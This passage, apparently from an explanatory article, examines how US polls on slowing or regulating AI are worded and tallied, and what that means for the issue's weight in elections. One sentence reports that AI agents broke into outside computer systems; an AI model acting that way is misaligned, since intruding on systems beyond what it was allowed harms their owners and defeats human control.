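The institute wants AI developers to slow down, so how it adds up the answers deserves a close look. It reports that 57 percent were not happy with the development of "expert-level" AI, which the survey distinguished from "superhuman" AI, under current conditions. That figure combines the 40 percent of all respondents who wanted to halt development until the AI was proven safe and controllable with the 17 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it. The word "Prohibition" in the report's title fits the 17 percent much better than the 40 percent, whose position resembles product regulation because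 it lets the developer go ahead after showing that the system is safe.

The sponsor's views don't seem to have produced unusual results, however. Pollsters with no such campaign have found similar levels of concern:

- In the institute's survey, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.
- Nearly 80 percent told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better.
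- AP-NORC found in October 2026 that 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

The highest figure comes from the question that gave people a reason to slow AI development and let them choose a mild slowdown. "Slowing or stopping" covers everyone from people who want a few more weeks of testing to people who want AI development to end. The AP-NORC question offered an easy middle option and gave no reason, which probably lowered the share who wanted a change. The first poll also took place before AI agents broke into outside computer systems, while the other two took place after.

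Reported support also depends on how pollsters group the answers. Quinnipiac's finding that 91 percent considered guardrails for AI important counts people who answered either "very" or "somewhat". AP-NORC's figure of about 80 percent for human control leaves out anyone whose answer was weaker than "very". If 60 percent of people call a policy very important and another 30 percent call it somewhat important, one pollster could report 60 percent support and another 90 percent.

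Differences in wording make it hard to tell whether fear of catastrophe has grown. In March 2025 the polling company YouGov found 37 percent of Americans concerned that AI could end the human race. In September 2026 Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence. Concern probably rose after a year and a half of rapid progress and several alarming incidents. But ending the human race is a more extreme outcome than threatening it, and Quinnipiac asked explicitly about future AI, so the wording may explain part of the 36-point gap.

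### Broad agreement and its weight in elections

People can support a policy in a poll without caring enough to vote on it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 voters want the government to test AI systems and 20 don't. If 2 supporters and 3 opponents would change their vote over the issue, a politician who introduces the tests loses a vote overall. The poll would still show 80 percent support, because it counts weakly and strongly held views equally.

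Asking people to rank AI against inflation, health care and other issues would show more about its weight in an election than asking whether it is important, because people can call any number of issues important. In the Quinnipiac poll, for example, 81 percent put safety before innovation, but 69 percent also agreed that staying ahead of China is important. Claims Journal points out that it is unclear which goal respondents would choose if they had to.

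The Annenberg survey provides indirect evidence that AI had not yet become a typical partisan issue by early 2026. Respondents were asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", more than in any other area. Still, 73 percent of Democrats and only 8 percent of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap is large, but it is about 10 points smaller than the gaps on immigration and the economy.

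Weak party loyalty on an issue can help a campaign, because people have less reason to reject a message from the other side. It can also mean that voters don't think much about the issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center stresses the opportunity and suggests that either party could gain by persuading the public that its approach is right.

By the autumn of 2026, AI had become more prominent in American politics, and many candidates from both parties were campaigning against its expansion. Claims Journal attributes this largely to fears about jobs and to local anger over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In September, 72 percent of Americans said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65 percent in March, and many people blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. Higher electricity bills are neither a product defect nor a natural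 disaster, so some of the voters who most want to restrain AI may have reasons that neither framing addresses.
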